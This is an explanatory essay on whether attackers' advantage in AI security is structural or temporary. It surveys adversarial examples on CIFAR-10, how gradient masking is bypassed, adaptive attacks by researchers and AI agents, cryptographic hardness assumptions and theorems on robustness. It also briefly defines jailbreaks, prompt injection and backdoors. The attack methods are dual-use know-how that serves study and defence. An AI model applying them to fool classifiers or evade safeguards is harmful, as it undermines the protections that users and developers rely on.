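# When the defender's disadvantage in AI security is structural and when it is temporary

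## What would make an attacker's advantage permanent

AI security is the study of how to attack and protect machine-learning systems. In several parts of the field, attackers have beaten most published defences. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in a primer for policymakers that defenders "appear to be losing", and added that developers often cannot patch a flaw in a machine-learning system the way they would patch ordinary software.

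Defenders who have lost so far will not necessarily keep losing. Their disadvantage is structural if it follows from a theorem or from the terms of the contest, so that better tools within those terms cannot remove it. It is temporary if it comes from weak tools, weak testing or low spending, and shrinks as these improve. A company should spend more on defence if its disadvantage is temporary, but change the terms if it is structural, for instance by keeping a model's inner workings private or by giving the model less power to do damage.

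### Five problems and the terms of a contest

Five problems show the pattern. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after pixel changes too faint to see. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests. (In prompt injection, a closely related attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, so that the model acts against its own user.) A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that a particular input feature, called a trigger, sets off. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text or images that a detector can find, and the attacker wants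 to remove it without spoiling the content. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, and the attacker tries to bring the knowledge back. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and modify.

Nobody can say whether a defence works without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For an image classifier, the threat model might be that the attacker wants any wrong label and can change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. A defence that works against 3% changes may fail against 6% changes. The attacker's knowledge matters as much. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can calculate which tiny change to an input does the most harm. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs,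 so they have to work by trial and error, or build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Trial and error takes queries, which cost money and which the model's owner can count.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target tasks on which an attack achieves its goal. A low rate shows little about a defence if it was tested only against existing attacks. A proper test uses adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Cryptographers have held to this standard since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Designs leak and take years to replace, whereas a key can be changed in a moment. The principle is hard to satisfy in machine learning because many defences have no key, so an attacker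 who knows the design has nothing left to discover.

### The one-gap argument, and why ciphers survive it

The usual argument for a lasting attacker's advantage is that a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one, and that the attacker moves last, after studying the defences. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to AI, arguing that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than defending everything. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds a thought experiment in which a superior defensive AI finds and fixes a million likely weaknesses, while an inferior offensive AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand lies outside the million, the attacker has a way in. For example, if the defender has fixed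 99.9% of all weaknesses and the attacker's thousand are independent random draws, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

That result depends heavily on the random draw. Lohn also considers the case where the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds and more, and there the weaker attacker fails. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence. One of the defensive arguments reverses the one-gap argument, because an attacker often has to get through every layer of protection and a slip at any layer can reveal the attempt. The attacker also doesn't always move last. With a backdoor, the attacker moves first, and the defender can then take time to inspect, test and retrain the model. If defenders still lose in that case, the cause must be something other than the attacker moving last.

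Cryptography is the clearest counterexample. The attacker knows the cipher's design, moves last, and needs only one gap, the key, which is there by design. The attacker still loses because of how the work grows. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit adds almost no work for the defender but doubles the work of a brute-force search, which tries every key. A 128-bit key means up to 2^128 trials, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all.

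This assumes that no shortcut exists, and people have looked hard for one. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a new attack on a seven-round version. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), it improved on the best previous attack, which dated from 2013. The new attack still needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and the full ten-round cipher remains unbroken.

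Machine learning lacks two of the properties that help make ciphers secure. First, a guess that matches 127 of a key's 128 bits still decrypts to gibberish, so a codebreaker can't tell that it was close. With a model, a slightly better attack often gets a slightly higher score, which the attacker can use to improve it step by step. Second, a cipher can treat all wrong keys alike, whereas a model has to respond sensibly to inputs nobody has seen before.

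Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a way to make the contrast exact. They write F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One of their measures of the balance is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, so a larger ratio means an easier attack. They study how the ratio changes as D grows. For a cipher with an n-bit key, D rises at most modestly with n while A rises as 2^n, so the ratio falls towards zero.

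Most conflicts are harder for the defender. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first, because the attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. Past some level it favours the defender, who begins to cover the whole surface. A complete border wall, for example, is far more than twice as useful as one along half the border, because an invader can walk round the partial wall.

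So a losing streak might be an early part of this curve, and a temporary disadvantage can get worse before it gets better. For AI, the main question is whether the defender can ever cover every possible attack. The number of possible prompts to a language model is practically endless, so blocking bad ones individually covers almost none of them. A defence has to deal with whole classes of attack at once. A certified defence is the strictest way to do this, because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds.

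### What the evidence can and cannot show

People call a disadvantage structural or temporary on four quite different grounds, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

An unconditional theorem is the strongest reason to consider an attacker's advantage permanent. Its proof uses no unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute, so if it rules out a defence, no future tool will provide that defence where the theorem's conditions hold. The proof cannot show whether real systems meet those conditions. For example, a theorem about data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere is relevant to an image classifier only to the extent that photographs resemble such data.

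A hardness result is a proof that no efficient algorithm can do a task if a stated cryptographic assumption holds. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The result concerns how running time grows, and the task may still be feasible at the sizes people use or in the cases they meet. If the assumption turns out to be false, the proof no longer shows that the task is hard.

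Other theorems hold only if the attacker has certain tools, such as a reliable way to judge whether an edited text is still as good as the original. They don't prove that any attacker has these tools. How much they matter in practice can change, because a tool that is hypothetical one year may be available the next.

In some areas, nearly all the evidence is a record of broken defences. This record shows that particular designs failed, and often that their designers tested them badly, but it cannot show that the next design will fail. Twenty broken defences built on the same idea are little more evidence than one, and researchers who fail to break a defence may never publish the attempt. Codebreakers had succeeded for centuries before modern ciphers arrived, but extrapolating from their record would have wrongly predicted that AES would be broken too.

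A system's record of surviving attacks is also evidence that it is secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that best practice in cryptography is to trust systems that have survived repeated attempts to break them. But that trust is provisional. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had reached the third round of a selection process at NIST, the American standards institute, when Anthropic published an attack on it by Claude Mythos Preview on 28 July 2026. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

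All four grounds depend on a definition of winning. A good cipher's output should look like random noise to anyone without the key, and cryptographers have a precise test for this. Nobody has a comparable test for "harmful" text or for knowledge a model has "forgotten", and Javier Rando and co-authors argue that such undefined goals hold back much of the work on language models. When the goal is undefined, a broken defence may only mean that the attacker and defender understood the goal differently.

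### Some models, or all of them

A hardness result often shows only that there is a model that no efficient method can defend. Readers easily mistake this for the much stronger claim that no model can be defended by an efficient method. To prove the weaker claim, a theorist can build a single peculiar model, perhaps with a cryptographic puzzle hidden inside it. Such a proof does not rule out an efficient defense for a model that contains no such puzzle.

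In cryptography, too, some instances of a problem are easy while others appear hopeless. Many newer systems depend on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) reports a machine-learning attack that solves versions of it in which the secret consists of small numbers, most of them zero. The attack recovers less sparse secrets than earlier ones did, but it does not solve the general problem.

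If some models cannot be defended, the consequences for the defender depend on who chooses the model. A developer worried about adversarial examples chooses what to build and can avoid those models. With a backdoor, the attacker may have trained the model and would choose one that cannot be defended, so the attacker needs only one such model to exist.

On the attacking side, it is similarly easy to confuse "every defence has some attack that beats it" with "one attack beats every defence". If the first claim is true, each attack could still take a team of experts six months, whereas the second means that attackers only have to do the work once.

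### The unproved assumptions, and what 2026 did to them

Hardness results in AI security lean mainly on three assumptions, and nobody has proved any of them.

The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that the security of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over a public channel, is also unproven.

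In the learning with errors problem, an attacker tries to recover a secret list of n whole numbers from many equations in those numbers. The equations use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value, like a clock, and each is off by a small random error. School algebra could recover the secret from about n exact equations, but here each step magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. According to *TAPAS* (2025), the problem is considered hard because no known algorithm, classical or quantum, solves it in polynomial time for certain settings.

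A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors do not help because each step needs the previous step's result. In the classic design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number N. The maker knows the two primes whose product is N and can use them to find the answer without doing all the squarings.

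In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. Every lower bound that depended on it is now unsupported. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't rule out one-way functions, because they require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them, and the new algorithm is slower than that. Still, the failure of one widely used assumption should slightly lower confidence in the others.

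Learning with errors drew more attempted attacks that year and held up well. In August Daniel Simon, a quantum-computing researcher, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a closely related problem. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, soon pointed to a computer-checked proof by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry that the computation the method needs, relative to its chance of success, grows exponentially. In November Anthropic released AI-discovered results on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie this family of problems. The main result is a quantum attack on some versions of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure, which designers add for efficiency. The attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

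CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest standard key sizes, vastly more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG reported no improved attack on the unstructured problem, the plain version described above, and counted other findings in the release as evidence that it is hard. Theorems that assume the plain version is hard therefore rest on an assumption that is, if anything, slightly better supported than it was a year ago.

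Time-lock puzzles are the most doubtful assumption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the November rumours that AI had broken RSA, an older encryption system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, were false. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but they exempted NIST's newer post-quantum standards and urged everyone to move to them, which suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs will not publish their methods. If the weaknesses make factoring feasible, the classic time-lock puzzle is broken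 too, because anyone who can factor N can use the maker's shortcut. Other designs avoid factoring, so a theorem that needs only some time-lock puzzle could still hold. One-way functions are safer still, since the assumption that they exist fails only if every candidate does.

When AI fails to break an assumption, how much confidence that failure justifies depends on how good the AI was. In July, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested models on AIMer, a signature scheme with a recently published weakness that appears when the same secret is reused with many public starting values. Some models broke it with 25 such values, but none did with 15, and none rediscovered the published method. Given what unreleased models had found by December, a failed attack from that summer is already outdated as evidence that an assumption holds.

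### Three questions for any case

Whether a given disadvantage is structural or temporary comes down to three questions.

1. What does the theorem cover? It may concern every model or one peculiar model, and an attacker with full access or one with a few queries. In some cases there is no theorem at all.
2. Do real systems meet its assumptions? These include assumptions about the data, about the attacker's tools and about cryptography.
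3. Has the attacker's cost risen? A defence that always falls in the end may still be worth having if breaking it used to take an afternoon and now takes a skilled team several months.

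## Defending image classifiers: the record from 2013 to 2026

One of the longest-running contests in AI security under fixed rules uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph is 32 pixels square, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The attacker has white-box access, may raise or lower every value by up to 8 (written as 8/255), and wins if the classifier gives a wrong label. The defender's score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier may label 95% of the unaltered images correctly and almost none of the altered ones.

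A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and the rules allow up to 17 settings for each, so a single photograph has roughly 10^3780 altered versions, far too many to test. A classifier's score therefore usually comes from a search for versions it misclassifies, and a poor search makes the classifier look safer than it is.

### The discovery

Two groups described such attacks in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they chose. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, a leading network of the time labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they were altered this way.

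Faint changes designed to fool a network that classified handwritten digits cut its accuracy to 0%, while random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left it right about half the time. Many images designed to fool one network also fooled others, which researchers call transfer. Between pairs of digit classifiers, the share of images that transferred ranged from 2% to 87%.

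The second group came from computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017). Their attack lowered the detector's suspicion score as far as possible while keeping the file within a set distance of the original. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the detector and trains a substitute on similar files. They concluded that such detectors are easy to evade.

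### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Both groups attacked the classifier by adapting the method normally used to train it. Training calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead calculates the gradient for the image's pixels and adjusts them to raise the loss.

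The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full 8, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and much stronger:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every value a small amount in the harmful direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to the limit.
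4. Repeat from the second step.

Adversarial training uses the attack as a defence, by teaching the network the right labels for the altered images. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on digits, but as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted, their search was too slow to make it practical. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it work on CIFAR-10 and expressed the aim in one formula:

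min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, S the set of permitted changes and δ one of those changes. E stands for the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change to each image. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the average loss low despite these changes. Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the computer runs a seven-step PGD attack on the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images. Each update therefore takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

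The resulting network labelled 87.3% of untouched images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Only the last figure is a fair summary, since an attacker would choose the strongest method. Training against the single-step attack failed, because the network learned to handle only the narrow range of images that attack produces and remained defenceless against PGD. Training against PGD also failed when Mądry and colleagues used very small networks, which assigned every image to the same class.

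How did they know that a better attack would not push 45.8% down to zero? They didn't, strictly speaking. But they had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. So far the conjecture has held up well: a much stronger set of attacks in 2020 lowered the figure only to about 44%. (The next section covers certified defences, such as randomized smoothing.)

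### Gradient masking and the broken defences

Most other defences of those years failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were wrong. The most common reason was gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool.

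Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 20 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The designer runs PGD, sees it fail and reports high robust accuracy. But larger changes within the allowed limit still push values across a rounding boundary, and images that fool the classifier still exist. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes masking as breaking the attacker's search while leaving the boundaries between classes mostly unchanged.

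An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by calculating the gradient as if that step were absent, by crafting inputs that fool a similar network without the step and using them on the original, or by sending many inputs and observing how the output changes. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Designers often masked gradients by accident. Kurakin and colleagues point out that even some forms of adversarial training lead a network to mask its gradients.

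Three re-evaluations showed how widespread the problem was. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them. Some of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. The papers claimed that the defences withstood white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, under the threat model set out in each defence's paper. The other two defences used adversarial training.

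By 2020 designers knew that they had to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry took thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had generally done so, and broke them all. They tailored an attack to each defence rather than relying on a single new technique. They worked out why existing attacks failed on it and designed the new attack accordingly, and the result was often simpler than what the designers had tried.

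The 2018 count is the most informative of the three. It covered a full year of defended classifiers from one conference, so picking easy targets can't explain why seven of the nine were vulnerable. However, the count measures the quality of testing. Each of the seven was already vulnerable when its paper appeared, and a competent adaptive attack would have revealed it, so the count shows little about whether a robust classifier is possible.

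The 2020 failures are harder to attribute to ignorance, because Carlini and colleagues had advised designers in 2019 to try as hard as possible to break their own defences once they had finished them. This is difficult for designers to do when publication depends on their failing to break the defence. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests still use unverified code and unequal computing budgets, which can give a false sense of security.

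### Thirty points in seven years

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, made it much harder to publish a weak test of a defense. It runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a third searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, and the fourth uses no gradients, so ordinary gradient masking does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

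Later that year Croce, Hein and others used AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They excluded kinds of defence that tend only to hinder gradient attacks. Designers can end up building defences that withstand AutoAttack but no other attack. RobustBench therefore also invites adaptive attacks on its entries and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

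With a common test, progress is visible. These are leading scores for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Year | What the defence added | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | about 44% |
| 2019 | Half a million extra photographs without human labels | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks and better tuning | about 66% |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of synthetic images from an image generator | 70.7% |
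| 2024 | A better balance of network size, data and training time | 73.7% |
| 2024 | A filter that suppresses small fluctuations inside the trained network | 75.3% |

The first two years added about 15 points, and the next five added about 16. Nearly every leaderboard entry still uses adversarial training, with more data, more computing power or both. Network size matters as much as data. *Initial Query*, a web page that reproduces part of the leaderboard, lists a small network that reached 58.5% with the help of 100 million synthetic images. A much larger network reached about 66% with the same method and data.

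The year alone is a poor guide to a defence's strength. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 defence at 43.2%, slightly below the 2017 method. The 2020 defence was designed to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires.

Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues, who produced the 73.7% model, also estimated how high robust accuracy could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these factors. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had allocated their computing power inefficiently. With a better allocation, the team beat the previous record using 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network. But the formulas predicted that robust accuracy would rise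 ever more slowly and level off at around 90%, and the team judged that computing power alone could not practically raise scores far above their own.

The team then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer showed what the original label said. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a change of 8 per value can make a blurry cat unrecognisable, and no defender can be expected to classify such an image correctly.

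A score of 75% is 25 points short of perfect but only about 15 short of what people manage. If the estimate of human performance is right, the last ten points are structural, because they come from the rules of the contest and better tools cannot recover them. The other 15 look temporary. That gap has been shrinking, though narrowing it has taken increasing resources. The human study was small, so the boundary between the structural and temporary parts could easily be several points off.

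Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. A company that is rarely attacked may reasonably choose the ordinary model. After more than a decade of research on robustness to small pixel changes, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

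### AI agents that break defences

A good adaptive attack used to require an expert with time, which is one reason so many weak defences were published. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could write these attacks. They collected 51 working implementations of real defences from 46 papers and added 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within the limit. It succeeded if the altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its usual level.

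In March 2025, the best agent on the real defences, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. The best agent on the exercises, built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24, or 75%. By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had combined several agents to break 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences.

The breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows where the difficulty lay. In 20 of the 51 cases the agent never got the defence's code to run in a usable form, and in another nine it could not produce a usable gradient. Of the 22 defences that remained, it broke half. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Most of the "survivors" therefore owed their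 survival to messy or old software. (People struggled with it too: of 211 suitable papers with public code, the researchers could get only 46 to work after a few hours on each.)

AI models have become far better at long software tasks since mid-2025, so an agent built today would probably break many more defenses. Agents are already inventing attacks as well as running known ones. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI research agent devised white-box attacks on language models, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

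The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which matters more for honest testing than their success rate. At that price, a designer has no good excuse for omitting an automated adaptive attack, and a reviewer can run one without waiting for a specialist. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check the altered images and count the errors, but a failed one proves little unless the agent at least got the code running and found a usable gradient.

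### Whether the rules favour the attacker

Some security researchers think research evaluations give attackers too many advantages. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that attackers rarely have white-box access or unlimited attempts in practice, because companies deploy a classifier as one part of a larger system. That system can limit queries, watch for suspicious behaviour and block accounts. A defence that would be useful in such a system may go unpublished because reviewers expect it to make the model almost perfect on its own.

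In one published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records, the attacker is assumed to be a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the detector. Even in the weaker version of the attack, they know roughly 30% of a week's access records, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day would know of about 140 that week. A hospital employee with this much access would be a security problem with or without machine learning.

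Experiments support the view that the attacker's access to the model makes a large difference. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 45.8% against white-box PGD, but 64.2% when the attacker had to build the images on a separately trained copy. The winning defence at a 2017 competition cleaned up images before classifying them. It worked against rivals who had no access to its internals, although Kurakin and colleagues note that such defences fail against white-box attackers.

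Secrecy and monitoring have limits. Monitoring catches an attacker who sends thousands of odd queries, but one who builds the attack on a substitute model may need to send only the finished image. Kurakin and colleagues reported that from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer between models, depending on the models and data. Attackers normally have white-box access to an open-weight classifier.

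The rules also restrict the attacker more than is realistic. Somebody trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to keep each pixel change within 8/255, and can crop the picture, rotate it or cover part of it. Carlini and colleagues concede in their 2019 guidelines that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it as a minimum test because a classifier that cannot withstand faint changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. A CIFAR-10 score, high or low, therefore does not establish whether a deployed filter is safe or whether the system around it will fail.

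## Why small image changes fool classifiers: what the theorems prove

Since 2018, theorists have tried to determine whether faint changes would fool every possible image classifier, a question the record of broken defences cannot settle. Their best-known argument uses a fact about high-dimensional space called concentration of measure. For many kinds of data, almost all of the data lies close to any region that contains at least 1% of it. So if a classifier gets at least 1% of inputs wrong, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong.

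### Concentration of measure

The argument is easiest to follow with Gaussian data. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A classifier gets 1% of these images wrong. The errors could form any shape, but the shape that best protects the other images is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape containing 1% of the data has at least as many images near it. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state as follows. If a share α of the data is misclassified, the share within distance ε of an error is at least

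Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For α = 1%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33. Adding a shift of 2.33 gives Φ(0) = 50%, so at least half of all images are within 2.33 standard deviations of an error. A shift of 4.65 raises that minimum to 99%.

That distance is about 4% of the length of a typical image, which is √3072, or about 55. The length grows with the number of values in the image, but the distance doesn't. For an image 224 pixels square, which has 150,528 values, the distance is only 0.6% of the length.

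*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) proves a similar result for an invented task, in which a classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If the classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√500, or 0.10. Real networks behaved much as the theory predicts. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet projected gradient descent (PGD) found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

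Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any data that concentrates in this way, such as random strings of n bits. According to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), an attacker who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise a classifier's error rate on such strings from 1% to 50%.

These results apply only to classifiers that already make some errors. A perfect classifier exists for the two spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues found it by training a simpler network on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies almost every point correctly, attacked or not, after training on a modest amount of data.

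Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers too. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each value between 0 and 1, and consider a class whose label the classifier assigns to no more than half the cube. In the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the chance that a random image from this class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a different label is at least

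1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly. In that case, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for images of CIFAR-10's size. If U is very large, the formula guarantees nothing.

### Whether photographs meet the conditions

Photographs are spread unevenly through the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, while nearly every random combination of pixel values looks like static. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real image classes occupy, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For the seeds at 32 pixels square, the average class fitted into a box with a volume of about exp(−0.8 × 3072), or one part in 10^1067. U must then be at least 10^1067, and the theorem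 guarantees nothing until the change is about 28 units long, half the cube's diagonal. The classes were confined even more tightly at 96 pixels square. The estimate is rough, since the team had only 300 original seed photographs per class and generated the rest by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But it would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to guarantee anything about faint changes.

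The CIFAR-10 rules weaken the argument further, because they limit how much each value can change (8/255), not the overall length of the change. With independent Gaussian values, errors are hardest for such an attack to reach when they depend on a single value, for example when the classifier is wrong on every image in which one particular pixel is extremely bright. With a 1% error rate, the attacker then has to change that value by 2.33 standard deviations to cause errors on half the images. If a standard deviation is a quarter of the range from black to white, 8/255 is only an eighth of a standard deviation, and the theorem guarantees only that the attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to about 1.4%.

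Researchers have also measured concentration directly, by searching a dataset for a set of images that contains, say, 5% of the data and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. A classifier whose errors were exactly that set would be about as robust as concentration allows. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared such sets with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, that network misclassified 12.7% of ordinary images and 53% under attack. The search found a set containing 14.2% of the images that grew to only 29.2% when the images within the attacker's reach were added. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap was much smaller. Attacks succeeded on 10.7% of images, and the best set found grew to 8.3%.

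With a better search, Prescott and colleagues found a set in CIFAR-10 that grew from 5.2% to only 6.3%. They concluded that concentration is "not an important factor" in the weakness of existing classifiers on these datasets. This is strong evidence against the geometric explanation, but the search only chooses which images to get wrong. It doesn't show that a computer can learn a rule that gets all the others right.

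Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, tried to make the estimate more realistic. They used records of how several people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and found that the best robust networks tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous. They therefore searched only for error sets at least as ambiguous as those networks' errors. For a classifier that gets at least 8% of ordinary images wrong, this lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time scored 66%, and the record has since reached 75.3%, so by this estimate most of the gap has closed. But the ceiling would be higher for a classifier with fewer ordinary errors, and a better search might also raise the estimate.

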